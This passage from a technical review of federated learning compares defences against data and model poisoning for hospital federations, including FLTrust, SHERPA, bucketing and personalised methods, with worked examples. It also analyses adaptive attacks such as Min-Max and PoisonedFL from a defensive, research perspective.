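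Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, use trusted data to train a model instead of testing one. In each round, the server trains the shared model on a "root dataset" of about 100 trusted examples, which gives it an update of its own, Δ₀. It then calculates the following for each client's update Δₖ:

trust score sₖ = max(0, cos(angle between Δₖ and Δ₀))

rescaled Δₖ = Δₖ · ‖Δ₀‖ / ‖Δₖ‖

The combined update is the average of the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score:

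combined update = Σ (sₖ · rescaled Δₖ) / Σ sₖ

Suppose the model has two parameters and the server's own update is (1, 0):

| Client | Update | Cosine | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Hospital B | (1.2, −1.6) | 0.6 | 0.6 | (0.6, −0.8) |
| Attacker | (−10, 0) | −1 | 0 | (−1, 0) |

The combined update is (0.71, 0), whereas a plain average would be (−2.67, −0.33). The attacker gains nothing from the length of its update. Overstating the size of its dataset would not help either, because, as Perifanis and Pavlidis point out, the formula does not use the number of examples a client claims to have.

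Cao and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered by removing them. On handwritten digits, the full version had an error rate of 5% to 6%. When the method counted negative cosines, the error was 28% without an attack and at least 90% with one. Without rescaling, a scaled backdoor attack raised the error to 94%. Rescaling also lengthens short updates, so a client that has hardly trained can have as much influence as one that has trained fully.

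Of FLTrust's tests, the one on images of colorectal cancer tissue most resembles a hospital federation. It had 40 clients, eight of them malicious, and a root dataset of 100 images. Without an attack, FLTrust and plain averaging both had an error rate of 10%. Under five different attacks, FLTrust's error rate was at most 14%, while plain averaging's reached 64%. On handwritten digits, FLTrust withstood existing attacks even when 90% of clients were malicious. The clients' data still mattered, since a model trained only on the 100 trusted digits had an error rate of 21%.

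### Looking beyond accuracy

A test of overall accuracy misses backdoors and can even rank a poisoned model above a clean one. In one of Cao and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, plain averaging produced a model whose backdoor worked every time, yet its error rate on ordinary digits was 2%, compared with 4% without an attack. Cao and colleagues suspect that the error fell because the attackers' additional training examples made the data more varied. Measuring accuracy separately for each class would help against label flipping, but not against a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the validation set.

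The server can instead examine how a model processes its inputs. *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (2025) describes a method in which the server runs every client's model on the same samples and measures how much each model's internal responses differ between each pair of samples. The server then excludes clients whose patterns are outliers and repeats the search until it finds no more. This could reveal a backdoored model that answers ordinary inputs correctly. However, the server is again comparing clients with each other, which is difficult with only three hospitals.

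Raza, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Using Anomaly Detection to Detect Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications*, avoid that comparison by using a reference model:

1. The server trains the reference model on part of a public dataset.
2. It records the activations (the internal values the model computes) in the last convolutional layer for each example, together with the input and the model's output.
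3. It trains a second model, the auditor, to recognise these records as normal.
4. In each round, it loads a client's parameters into the reference model, runs the rest of the public data through it and calculates the percentage of examples that the auditor classifies as abnormal.
5. It excludes the client if this percentage exceeds a threshold.

The threshold is h_test + |h_test − h_train|, where h_test and h_train are the reference model's own percentages on the public test and training data. For heart recordings, the threshold was 15 + 10 = 25%.

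Raza and colleagues tested the method with two honest clients and one attacker, which tried eight kinds of data and model poisoning. Each honest client had 40% to 50% fewer examples of one class:

| Task | Threshold | Honest clients | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart recordings | 25% | 9.7–22.1% | 47.7–100% |
| Human activities | 30% | 10.0–23.5% | 81.2–100% |

The auditor classified every client correctly, even though three clients are too few for Krum. However, one honest client came within three points of the exclusion threshold, so a hospital with more unusual data might have been excluded. The attacker's lowest value came from swapping the labels of only two classes. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that the method would miss small amounts of poison and is unsuitable for rare diseases and rapidly changing viruses, because the public data would not represent them.

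*SHERPA* (Sandeepa, Siniarski and colleagues) compares which input features each client's model relies on. It measures this with SHAP values, which divide a model's output among the input features. Suppose a fraud model uses a payment's amount and destination. For one payment, it gives a fraud probability of 10% with neither feature, 50% with only the amount, 20% with only the destination and 80% with both. Adding the amount first raises the probability by 40 points, and adding it second raises it by 60, so its SHAP value is the average, 50 points. The same calculation gives the destination a value of 20 points. The two values add up to the 70-point rise from 10% to 80%.

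The server calculates SHAP values for every client's model and every class, then groups them with HDBSCAN, the clustering algorithm that FLAME also uses. Honest clients' values for the digit 7 should form one cluster. If a client has swapped the labels 1 and 7, its values for 1 end up among the other clients' values for 7, which raises its suspicion score. The server excludes clients with above-average scores. The operator can also show a flagged hospital which parts of a scan its model relies on, and this might help the hospital find a coding error.

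SHERPA needs very little data. Sandeepa and colleagues used one image for handwritten digits and ten records for network intrusion. The inputs can come from the data the provider used to train the first version of the model or from a generator, or they can be all zeros. With only two classes, however, one input may not be enough. On photographs of faces, detection was 56% accurate with one input and 94% with five.

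In tests with 20 clients, ten of which had random labels, SHERPA found 90% of the malicious clients on the digit data and flagged no honest ones. On intrusion records, it found 98% but also flagged 24% of the honest clients. It is less clear how well SHERPA would separate clients if the attackers swapped only two classes. In the published pseudocode, a cluster with mixed labels counts against every client in it, including the honest ones.

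### Who can supply the trusted data?

All these methods depend on suitable examples, except SHERPA, which can work without real data. Any single hospital's patients may not be typical of the federation. In the FLTrust example, suppose the root dataset came from patients like those of hospital A, so that the server's update was (0.8, 0.6). Hospital B's update would be at right angles to it and get a trust score of zero, the same as the attacker's. The model would then learn only from hospital A. *FoggyTrust* (2026) makes the same criticism, that FLTrust may give low trust scores to honest clients whose data differ from the root dataset.

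Cao and colleagues tested unrepresentative root datasets by taking a growing share of the 100 examples from one class. The table gives the model's error rate without an attack and under the worst of five attacks, one of which they designed specifically against FLTrust:

| Share from one class | Tissue: no attack | Worst attack | Photographs: no attack | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 10% | 14% | 18% | 20% |
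| 40% | 11% | 15% | 18% | 27% |
| 60% | 13% | 89% | 21% | 68% |
| 80% | 13% | 89% | 90% | 90% |

FLTrust tolerated a moderate class imbalance, which is encouraging for a hospital whose patients are scarce in the root dataset. But the experiment changed only how often each class occurred, so it provides no evidence about hospitals with different scanners or labelling habits.

The server's operator could label the trusted examples itself. This is easy for handwritten digits, but medical scans require a radiologist. In Perifanis and Pavlidis's pipeline, the provider trains the first version of the model on clean images, so it can keep 1,000 of them as a root dataset with little extra effort. The operator could also use a public dataset, but an attacker can download it too. Raza and colleagues note that a client can make its model score well on test examples by training on them.

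Kritharakis and colleagues suggest that a trusted client could act as the server, but every other client would then be judged against that client's patients. If every hospital contributed examples instead, the set would represent them all, but each would have to give up some confidential records. A malicious member could also falsify its share, which in a federation of five would be 20 of 100 examples. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may fail if the root dataset is poisoned.

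Synthetic data might avoid some of these problems. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) introduces SafeFL, in which the server tests clients' models on a synthetic dataset. One experiment had no attackers, so every flagged client was a false alarm. At the lowest noise level, SafeFL's clustering version flagged no clients, while FLTrust flagged 18%, FLDetector 35% and FLAME 43%. At the highest noise level, SafeFL flagged 11% and FLTrust 30%.

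Excluding honest clients can also make the model worse. Tsai, Yen and Chen (2026) note in *Assessing the Impacts of Imperfect Datasets on Client Selections in Federated Learning* that leaving out clients with unusual or noisy data may help, but that a heavily biased selection can harm learning. A low score is therefore a better reason to contact a hospital than to exclude it immediately. To calculate these scores, the server needs to see each client's update separately. If secure aggregation hides the updates, the server can test only the combined models of groups of clients.

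### Checking the data before training

Clients can also check their own data before training. These checks help against mistakes and outside tampering, but a dishonest organisation can usually fake the results.

The simplest rule is to limit dataset size. Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated phones whose poisoned datasets were up to 10,000 times as large as the average honest one. The damage grew slightly with size, and they concluded that a limit would be a highly effective defence against untargeted data poisoning. In a cross-silo federation, a limit also reduces the influence a client can gain by overstating its dataset size. If four clients have 1,000 records each and a fifth claims 6,000, a limit of 2,000 cuts the fifth client's weight from 60% to 33%.

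The limit does not show whether the claim is true, and a client that controls its software can train on more records than it reports. Secure hardware that attests to the training code could prevent this, but it can't verify that a diagnosis is correct. A limit can also reduce the weight of honest members that hold a lot of data. In the FLamby skin cancer dataset, a limit of 5,000 images would reduce the largest hospital's weight from 53% to 32%.

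A client can find false labels by asking a second expert to relabel a random sample. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong label. If only 0.5% are wrong, the chance falls to 26%, so relabeling is more likely to find a faulty export script than a few planted records. A dishonest client can report that it found no errors. An outside auditor would be harder to deceive, but would need access to confidential records and might see only the ones the client chose to show.

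Members can also compare summary statistics, such as the share of patients with each diagnosis. If 20% of a hospital's scans normally show benign tumours and 5% malignant ones, a script that swaps the two codes will reverse these figures. But if someone relabels 50 benign scans as malignant and 50 malignant ones as benign, the totals stay the same. An unusual figure may also reflect a real difference between hospitals' patients, and a lying client can report whatever figures its partners expect.

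Provenance records show which device or supplier produced each piece of data, when, and who has changed the data since. If a laboratory instrument gave wrong readings for two weeks, the hospital can use these records to find and remove the affected results. A digital signature from the device or supplier makes later changes detectable, including the client's. But a badly calibrated sensor will sign a wrong reading too, and the signature does not cover labels that the client adds afterwards. A dishonest client can also leave out genuine records or rewrite any log that it alone controls.

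Licciardi, Leo and Carbone (2026), in *Wavelet Scattering Transform and Fourier Representation for Offline Detection of Malicious Clients*, automate part of this work. Their method, Waffle, looks for damaged data before the first training round:

1. The server takes public data of the same general kind as the clients' data and simulates clients, half with clean data and half with blurred or noisy data. It trains a classifier to tell them apart.
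2. Each real client combines the main directions in which its data vary into a single vector. It applies a mathematical transform that separates coarse patterns from fine detail and sends the result to the server.
3. The server classifies the results and excludes the clients that appear to have damaged data.

Licciardi and colleagues tried two transforms. The Fourier transform breaks the vector into waves of different frequencies, which helps because noise adds fine detail and blurring removes it. The wavelet scattering transform does something similar at several scales, but small shifts and distortions affect it less. It is also hard to reverse, so it reveals less about the underlying records.

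The wavelet version was more precise. When 90% of clients had damaged images, every client it flagged was malicious. In a smaller test on text, 40 of 100 clients were malicious. The server again flagged no honest clients, but the F1 score of 0.73 implies that it missed more than 40% of the malicious ones. Excluding those it found raised the model's accuracy from 38.5% to 42.7%, compared with 44.8% without an attack.

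Waffle could help find a faulty scanner or sensor before it affects the shared model. But an honest hospital with an old scanner might look like an attacker, and Licciardi and colleagues acknowledge that weak noise can occur naturally. The client calculates its result from the inputs alone, so the server would not detect swapped diagnoses. A dishonest client could also calculate its result from clean records and then train on falsified ones. Licciardi and colleagues leave backdoors and model poisoning to future work.

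## Can a malicious client be told apart from an honest one with unusual data?

Most of the detectors described so far flag clients whose updates differ from the rest, so they can also flag an honest hospital with unusual patients. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proved in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* that no algorithm can always tell such a client from a malicious one using only their updates. Some researchers avoid the problem by assuming that every client is honest, as in *LEAN* (2026), a method for clients with poor connections and varied data.

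### Two federations that look the same

Suppose 20 equally weighted clients train a model with one parameter, x. Client k's loss is ½(x − aₖ)², so aₖ is the value that suits its data best. That value is 0 for 18 of the clients and 10 for the other two. There are two possible explanations:

- All 20 clients are honest. The best shared value is then the average, 1.
- The two clients at 10 are malicious and have made up their data. The best value for the 18 honest clients is then 0.

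The server receives the same updates in both cases, so it has to give the same answer, even though the correct answer is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. The safest answer is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 in both cases, whereas 0 or 1 would be wrong by 1 in one of them. Choosing between 0 and 1 at random would be worse, with an expected squared error of 0.5 instead of 0.25.

The same argument works for other numbers. Let δ be the fraction of clients that might be malicious and a the value they ask for, while everyone else asks for 0. The two possible answers are δa and 0, so the best compromise is wrong by δa/2. Karimireddy and colleagues measure heterogeneity by ζ², the average squared distance between the honest clients' gradients and their mean. If all clients are honest, ζ² = δ(1 − δ)a², and therefore

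squared error of the best compromise = (δa/2)² = δζ² / (4(1 − δ))

In the example, δ is 0.1 and ζ² is (18 × 1² + 2 × 9²)/20 = 9, which gives 0.25 again. The general theorem is that every algorithm has an error of at least order δ·ζ² on some federations.

More rounds of training don't help, because the malicious pair can respond in every round exactly as two honest hospitals at 10 would. A detector that checks for inconsistency over time, such as FLDetector, would find none. The problem is worse in small federations. If one of five hospitals asks for 10 and the rest ask for 0, the right answer is 2 if that hospital is honest and 0 if it is malicious, so the best compromise is wrong by 1 either way. With three hospitals, it is wrong by 1.7.

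The theorem describes the worst case, in which an attacker sends updates that could plausibly come from an honest hospital. An attacker that reverses its updates or sends enormous ones may still be easy to find. The harm an attacker can hide also depends on ζ², so it is small when the honest clients are alike.

The proof also assumes that the server knows nothing about the clients except what they send. A second expert could settle the question by relabelling some of the pair's records, and even a rough judgement about the members helps. If the server's operator is 99% sure that the pair is honest, the answer with the lowest expected squared error is 0.99, not 0.5.

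Experiments have found the same difficulty. *ProDiGy* (2025) describes malicious updates as increasingly hard to distinguish from honest ones as the clients' data diverge. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports that FLDetector often failed to identify malicious clients during training and attributes this to non-IID data. Its own method, FLForensics, which searches for malicious clients after an attack, made few or no errors. However, a simplified version that used only the misclassified input flagged more than 10% of the honest clients on CIFAR-10 photographs.

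### Robust rules can fail without an attacker

Many robust aggregation rules are designed to find a typical update, but a federation with varied data may not have one. Suppose five honest hospitals send −1, 1, −1, 1 and −1. The average is −0.2, but the median and Krum both return −1, the same result they would give without the two hospitals that sent 1.

Karimireddy and colleagues compared aggregation rules on handwritten digits with about 20 simulated clients, all honest. They made each digit about half as common as the one before it and sorted the images by digit before dividing them among the clients, so about half of the clients held only the most common digit. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 89.9% and the coordinate-wise median 80.4%.

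The lower figures understate the failure because the test images were as unbalanced as the training images, with the three most common digits making up about 88% of the test set. Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that the models with less than 90% accuracy had learned only the two or three most common digits. If the digits were diagnoses, a model with 80% accuracy would miss most of the diseases it was supposed to recognise.

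The mimic attack exploits the same weakness by having all malicious clients copy the update of one honest client, preferably an unusual one. If five of 25 clients do this, the copied client's share of the average rises from 5% (one of 20 honest clients) to 24% (six of 25). Krum is especially vulnerable because it favours updates that are close to their neighbours, and these six are identical.

The second test had five mimics and 20 honest clients, most of which held one or two digits. Krum's accuracy fell to 37.3%, while plain averaging reached 92.7%. When all clients had the same mix of digits, every rule stayed above 90%, so the attack depended on differences between the clients' data.

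A mimic copies an honest client's update, so the server can't find anything wrong with the update itself. The server could notice that several clients had sent the same update, but it couldn't tell which of them had computed it. FoolsGold, which penalises clients that send similar updates, would remove the weight of all of them, including the honest one. The attack is harder in a real cross-silo federation because members can't normally see each other's updates.

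### Mixing updates before combining them

Bucketing makes the updates more alike before the server applies a robust rule. In each round, the server randomly sorts the clients into groups of s, averages the updates in each group and passes these averages to the rule. The table gives the accuracy in per cent that Karimireddy and colleagues measured with groups of two:

| Rule | No attack, imbalanced data | With bucketing | Mimic attack | With bucketing |
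|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

Bucketing helped every robust rule that had done badly, but none of them did better than plain averaging in these two tests. Centred clipping did almost as well as averaging even without bucketing, probably because it keeps part of every update rather than searching for a typical client. Karimireddy and colleagues used one fixed clipping limit for all attacks and left how to adjust it automatically as an open problem.

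Bucketing averages updates in groups of s, which divides the variance of the honest updates by s. It can also multiply the malicious share by s, because one bad update corrupts the average of its whole group. With 25 clients, five of them malicious, groups of two leave 13 averages, of which up to five are bad, so the malicious share can rise from 20% to 38%.

This can make bucketing unworkable in a small federation. Four hospitals form two groups, so one attacker spoils half the groups and leaves no honest majority. With six hospitals, one attacker spoils one of three groups. The median can tolerate that, but Krum's guarantee with bucketing requires the share of spoiled groups to stay below a quarter.

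Bucketing does not avoid the impossibility result either. In the 20-client example, groups of two leave at least eight of the ten averages at 0, so the median is still 0 and the unusual pair has no effect on it. With groups of five, the two unusual clients usually end up in different groups, which makes the four averages 0, 0, 2 and 2 and the median 1. That is the right answer if everyone is honest, but if the pair is malicious, it controls half of the groups.

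*Fixing by Mixing* criticises bucketing for depending on a random draw and proposes nearest-neighbour mixing instead. The server replaces each client's update with the average of the K − f updates closest to it, including that update itself, where K is the number of clients and f is the number of attackers the method is designed to withstand. The server then applies a robust aggregation rule to these averages.

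The researchers compared the two methods on handwritten digits with 17 clients, four of them malicious, and very uneven data (α = 0.1). They ran five attacks, including mimicry and label flipping. The table gives the accuracy in per cent under whichever attack did the most damage:

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |
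| Median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |

Mixing had the highest worst-case accuracy with every aggregation rule, although with the geometric median, bucketing did better against three of the five attacks. Even the best combination was 19 points below the 98.0% that averaging reached without an attack. These figures are somewhat optimistic because each is the highest accuracy at any point in training, and a server without test data would not know when to stop.

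The theoretical guarantee is weak for small federations. It uses κ, the worst-case error of a rule relative to the variance of the honest updates, and bounds the error after mixing by

new κ ≤ 8f/(K − f) · (κ + 1)

For a rule with κ = 1 and one attacker, the bound falls to 0.33 with 50 clients but rises to 4 with 5. Mixing might still help five hospitals, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

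Mixing also does not protect an honest minority. In the 20-client example with f = 2, each client at 0 stays there because 17 others have the same value. Each client at 10 has only one such neighbour, so the server averages the pair with 16 zeros and moves both to 1.1. Even a plain average of the results is then only 0.11, although the right answer is 1 if the pair is honest. The method in effect treats any group of f or fewer unusual clients as malicious.

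### Models large enough to suit everyone

Karimireddy and colleagues found a more favourable result for overparameterised models, which have enough parameters to fit all the training data. If one model can suit every honest client perfectly, the honest updates all shrink towards zero as training approaches that model. They then agree more and more, and an attacker's update stands out. The theorem replaces the fixed heterogeneity ζ² with the condition

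average squared difference between the clients' gradients and their mean ≤ B² · (squared length of the mean gradient)

Under this condition, training can approach an optimum despite the attackers if B² is less than 1/(60cδ), where c is a constant that depends on the aggregation rule. If c were 1 and one client in five were malicious, B² would have to be below 1/12, so the typical difference between a client's gradient and the mean could be at most 29% of the mean's length. Karimireddy and colleagues found that B² fell as they enlarged a digit-recognition network, but hospitals with different scanners and patients might not meet such a strict condition.

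Whether one model can fit every hospital's data depends on why the hospitals differ. If they use different scanners, a large enough model can learn to handle each scanner's images appropriately, but if two hospitals give the same image different labels, no model of any size can match both. The theorem also covers only the loss on honest clients' data. A large model may also have room for a backdoor, which need not raise that loss.

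### When the plain average is safer

The plain average did surprisingly well in the mimic test because the attackers' updates were of normal size. False labels alone can't make an update arbitrarily large either. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines the plain average's advantage when clients have false labels but otherwise follow the protocol.

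Their analysis assumes that the loss function is smooth, that clients have equally large datasets and that random variation within each client is limited. Two distances then determine the result. The first, ξ, is the largest distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest average, and the second, A, is the largest distance between a poisoned client's gradient and that average. After long training, the remaining errors are at most of the order of

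robust rule: ρ²·ξ²

plain average: δ²·A²

Here ρ measures how far the rule's result can lie from the honest average, relative to the distance of the farthest honest client. ρ is at least the smaller of δ/(1 − 2δ) and 1. With one poisoned client in five, ρ² is at least 0.11 and δ² is 0.04, so the plain average has the better guarantee if A is about as large as ξ.

Peng and colleagues also proved that no method that treats all clients alike can guarantee an error below the order of δ² times the smaller of A² and ξ². When A is no larger than ξ, the plain average matches this limit, so it is "order-optimal", meaning its error is within a constant factor of the best possible. In the 20-client example, the plain average's worst squared error is 1, compared with 0.25 for the best compromise.

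They showed that A and ξ are of similar size for a simple classifier if each honest client holds a single class that nobody else has. In their experiments, nine honest clients and one poisoned client trained on handwritten digits or photographs. The table gives the accuracy in per cent of a small network on the digits. It includes LFighter, a defence against label flipping that groups similar updates and discards the smaller, denser group:

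| α | False labels at the poisoned client | Plain average | Centred clipping | Trimmed mean | LFighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | all | 94.2 | 93.8 | 93.7 | 94.4 |
| 0.1 | none | 94.1 | 92.5 | 91.3 | 91.7 |
| 0.1 | all | 83.3 | 83.1 | 80.5 | 94.5 |
| 0.01 | none | 94.6 | 91.6 | 80.1 | 86.8 |
| 0.01 | 60% | 93.6 | 90.4 | 77.1 | 84.0 |
| 0.01 | all | 85.1 | 82.8 | 72.6 | 81.6 |

At α = 0.01, where most clients hold a single digit, the plain average was best whether or not there was an attack. With no false labels, the trimmed mean was 14.5 points less accurate than the plain average. When all of the poisoned client's labels were false, the plain average lost only 9.5 points. The ranking was broadly the same in further tests with two or three poisoned clients out of ten when each honest client had its own class.

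The result does not justify plain averaging in general. At α = 0.1, LFighter was 11 points better when all the poisoned client's labels were false. Hospitals usually have most diagnoses in common, so many federations probably resemble that case more than the extreme one. Peng and colleagues measured overall accuracy, so their results don't apply to backdoors.

Above all, the guarantee fails if a client can send an update of any size. A server could limit the size of updates with norm bounding, which might be a reasonable compromise for a federation of very different hospitals, although Peng and colleagues did not test it.

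### A separate model for each client

In the 20-client example, the server has to find one value for all clients. If each client could have its own model, the 18 could use 0 and the other two could use 10. Each group would get a value that suits its data, and nobody would need to know whether the two were honest.

Konstantin, Zachow and Mukhopadhyay (2026), in *Beyond Parameter Space*, propose such a method, called LIGHTYEAR. There is no central server, and each client decides whose models to use:

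1. Every client trains its model and sends it to all the others.
2. Each client examines its own model and the ones it received on private validation data. For every pair of examples, it calculates how similarly small changes to the last layer would affect the two predictions. The table of these values is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which describes how a model responds to further training.
3. It compares each received table with that of its own model. The agreement score is 1 if the two match apart from scale. It keeps the models that score at least 0.6.
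4. It moves its model towards the average of those it kept. The size of this step shrinks by 5% per round, so in round 20 it moves only 36% of the way.

Each client uses its own records as trusted data, so there is no need to find a validation set that represents everyone. The method also doesn't need an honest majority.

The tests included tumour detection in tissue images from five hospitals and handwriting recognition with eight clients. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent when malicious clients reversed the sign of their models. Ditto is an older method in which each client keeps a personal model close to a shared one.

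| Method | Tissue: 1 of 5 malicious | 4 of 5 | Handwriting: 1 of 8 malicious | 7 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 50.1 | 50.4 | 83.6 | 4.5 |
| Krum | 80.2 | 70.1 | 71.4 | 15.5 |
| Ditto | 58.3 | 50.1 | 84.3 | 0.9 |
| LIGHTYEAR | 95.8 | 95.4 | 90.6 | 86.9 |

On the tissue images, 50% is no better than chance. Ditto's poor results suggest that personal models offer little protection if they still depend on a shared model that an attacker can ruin.

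LIGHTYEAR's results are impressive, but cooperation may have contributed less to them than it appears. When four of five hospitals are malicious, the only honest one has no honest partners to learn from. If LIGHTYEAR rejected all four malicious models, its 95.4% is what a hospital can achieve alone. With three honest partners it reached 95.8%, so cooperation added only 0.4 points. The baselines did not include hospitals training alone, which would have shown how much cooperation helped. On handwriting, the gain from honest partners was larger, at nearly 4 points.

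Hospitals with unusual data can also lose their training partners. Konstantin and colleagues found the lowest agreement scores on the tissue images, where the clients differed most. They chose a cautious threshold because a low-scoring model from an honest client may still be useful. A hospital whose data resembles no other client's would still have to train alone, although it may have joined the federation because it had too few patients.

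The malicious clients in these tests added noise, reversed their models or sent random ones. False labels and backdoors would probably be harder to detect, because they leave most predictions unchanged. The method requires every client to send its model to every other client. Five hospitals would need 20 transfers per round instead of the ten needed with a server, and 50 would need 2,450 instead of 100. Each client also sees the others' individual models, which can reveal information about their patients.

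### Whom do false alarms hit?

An honest client's risk of a false alarm depends on how much its data differ from the others'. Suppose that, of 100 hospitals, one is malicious and ten are honest but have unusual data, perhaps because they are children's hospitals, rural clinics or specialist centres. A detector that flags these 11 and no others catches the attacker, but ten of the 11 hospitals it flags are honest.

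*Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) makes a similar criticism of methods that reward or select clients by their contribution. These methods tend to favour clients whose data fit the dominant pattern or improve overall performance, and to undervalue or exclude those with rare or minority data. As a result, they can penalise honest clients whose data do not conform.

Repeating the test doesn't necessarily correct such errors. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* repeats detection in every round because permanent removal could exclude honest clients. This helps a hospital that scores badly once by chance, but one with unusual patients may score badly every time.

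Small hospitals are at a further disadvantage if a robust rule weights clients by dataset size. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026), which tests robust rules on data from real hospitals, notes that the breaking point of such a rule depends on the malicious clients' share of the data rather than their number. By the same logic, one large hospital can outweigh several small hospitals that agree with each other.

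*Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* also separates the damage an attack does from the loss of the attacker's honest data. Suppose a model reaches 80% accuracy when all hospitals are honest, 74% without the largest one and 70% when that hospital attacks (the values are invented). Of the ten points lost under attack, six are due to the missing honest data and four to the attack itself. A perfect detector could recover only those four by excluding the hospital. If the server excluded the hospital by mistake when it was honest, the federation would lose six points.

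Excluding an honest client can also appear to improve the model. Suppose four general hospitals test a model on 1,000 patients each and a children's hospital tests it on 100 (again with invented values):

| | General hospitals | Children's hospital | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's hospital included | 90% | 85% | 89.9% |
| Children's hospital excluded | 91% | 60% | 90.2% |

Excluding the children's hospital would result in 40 fewer errors among the 4,000 other patients but 25 more among 100 children. Overall accuracy would rise, so a server that measures only overall accuracy would classify the hospital as a harmful client. The exclusion is hard to justify in a federation meant to serve all its members' patients.

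The general hospitals could reasonably prefer the second model for their own patients, and separate models would let them use it without applying it to the children. If the federation needs a single model, its operator should compare the two models' accuracy at each hospital before excluding anyone. The suspected hospital could misreport its results, so the comparison would be more reliable if an outside clinician checked a sample of its cases.

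## Do the defences hold against an attacker who knows them?

Many of the tests described so far used attacks that were not designed to evade the defence. An attacker who knows how the server recognises bad updates can send harmful updates that the server will accept. Because honest clients' updates differ, every defence has to accept a range of updates, and an attacker can stay within that range while pushing the model in a harmful direction every round.

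### A small bias in every round

In an invented example, a model has nearly finished training, and four honest hospitals send updates of −0.03, −0.01, 0.01 and 0.03 for one parameter. Which hospital sends which value varies from round to round. The four updates average zero, so the parameter should stay where it is. A fifth, malicious hospital sends −0.03 every round, the same value as one of the honest hospitals.

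| Rule | Movement per round | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −0.006 | −0.6 |
| Median | −0.01 | −1 |
| Trimmed mean, one value removed at each end | −0.01 | −1 |
| Krum | −0.03 | −3 |

Over 100 rounds, an honest hospital's random variation mostly cancels out, but a constant bias adds up. The robust rules do worse than the plain average here. Krum does worst because two of the updates are identical and it selects one of them every time.

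In practice, the honest hospitals' updates would pull the parameter back as it moved away from its best value. If those updates closed 10% of the distance each round, and the attacker kept matching the lowest of them, the drift would stop at −0.06 under plain averaging and at −0.3 under Krum. However, some parameters barely affect the loss, and the honest updates would hardly correct the drift in those.

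*A Little Is Enough* (2019) exploits the spread among honest updates. The malicious clients shift many parameters slightly, by a limited multiple of their standard deviation across the honest updates. The attack could disrupt training or plant a backdoor, and it evaded all the defences that existed at the time.

The usual formula for the size of the shift depends on the number of clients. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* points out that with one attacker in a federation of four or six hospitals, the formula gives zero, so the attacker would send the average. The paper therefore also tested a shift of one standard deviation, on heart disease records from four hospitals. This attack was the mildest on average, but it lowered accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital by 9.5 points under the median and 8.6 under the geometric median, compared with 0.3 under plain averaging.

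### Reversing the direction of the average

Many robust rules guarantee that their result lies close to the honest average, but *Fall of Empires* (2019) showed that such a result can still point the opposite way. Suppose four honest hospitals send −0.04, −0.01, 0.03 and 0.10, which average 0.02, and an attacker sends −0.01. The median and Krum both return −0.01. That is 0.03 from the honest average, less than the standard deviation of the honest updates (0.05), but it moves the parameter the wrong way. The plain average of all five updates is 0.014, which has the right sign.

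This attack is called inner-product manipulation because the inner product of two updates is negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. It works best late in training, when the average honest update is small compared with the differences between clients.

### Searching for the most harmful update

Other attackers search for the most harmful update that the server will still accept. Fang, Cao and colleagues published an attack in 2020 that can target a specific aggregation rule. The attacker estimates which way the honest clients are moving the model, then looks for the largest step in the opposite direction that the rule will accept.

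An attacker can use Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's Min-Max and Min-Sum attacks (2021) without knowing the aggregation rule. Min-Max keeps the malicious update no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. Min-Sum instead limits the sum of the malicious update's squared distances from the honest updates. Both limits loosen as the honest clients' data diverge. For example, if honest updates to one parameter range from 0.9 to 1.3, the lowest value a Min-Max attacker can send is 0.9. If they range from −1 to 3, the attacker can send −1.

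### Staying consistent across rounds

These attacks choose a new direction in each round, so part of their effect cancels out. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) measured this on handwritten digits with the trimmed mean as the defence. Late in training, Fang's attack reversed its direction on more than 40% of the parameters from one round to the next.

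The PoisonedFL attack picks one random direction at the start and keeps pushing the shared model that way. The attacker, who doesn't need to know the defence or any honest client's data, watches the model and sends smaller updates if it isn't moving in that direction.

Xie and colleagues tested it with 1,200 honest clients and 240 fake ones. The server selected 10% of these clients in each round. They gave the older attacks the advantage of access to every honest update. The table shows percentage error rates on CIFAR-10 photographs, where random guessing is wrong 90% of the time. FLCert is a certified defence, described below.

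| Defence | No attack | A Little Is Enough | Fang | Min-Max | Min-Sum | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 34.2 | 34.9 | 72.1 | 95.0 | 50.9 | 90.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 34.8 | 34.6 | 44.4 | 44.8 | 40.6 | 90.0 |
| Median | 34.5 | 34.3 | 52.0 | 54.6 | 46.0 | 90.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 34.7 | 35.2 | 50.0 | 49.0 | 49.0 | 90.0 |
| Norm bounding | 35.0 | 36.0 | 58.0 | 62.9 | 43.2 | 90.0 |
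| FLTrust | 34.8 | 34.2 | 33.4 | 34.3 | 46.5 | 88.8 |
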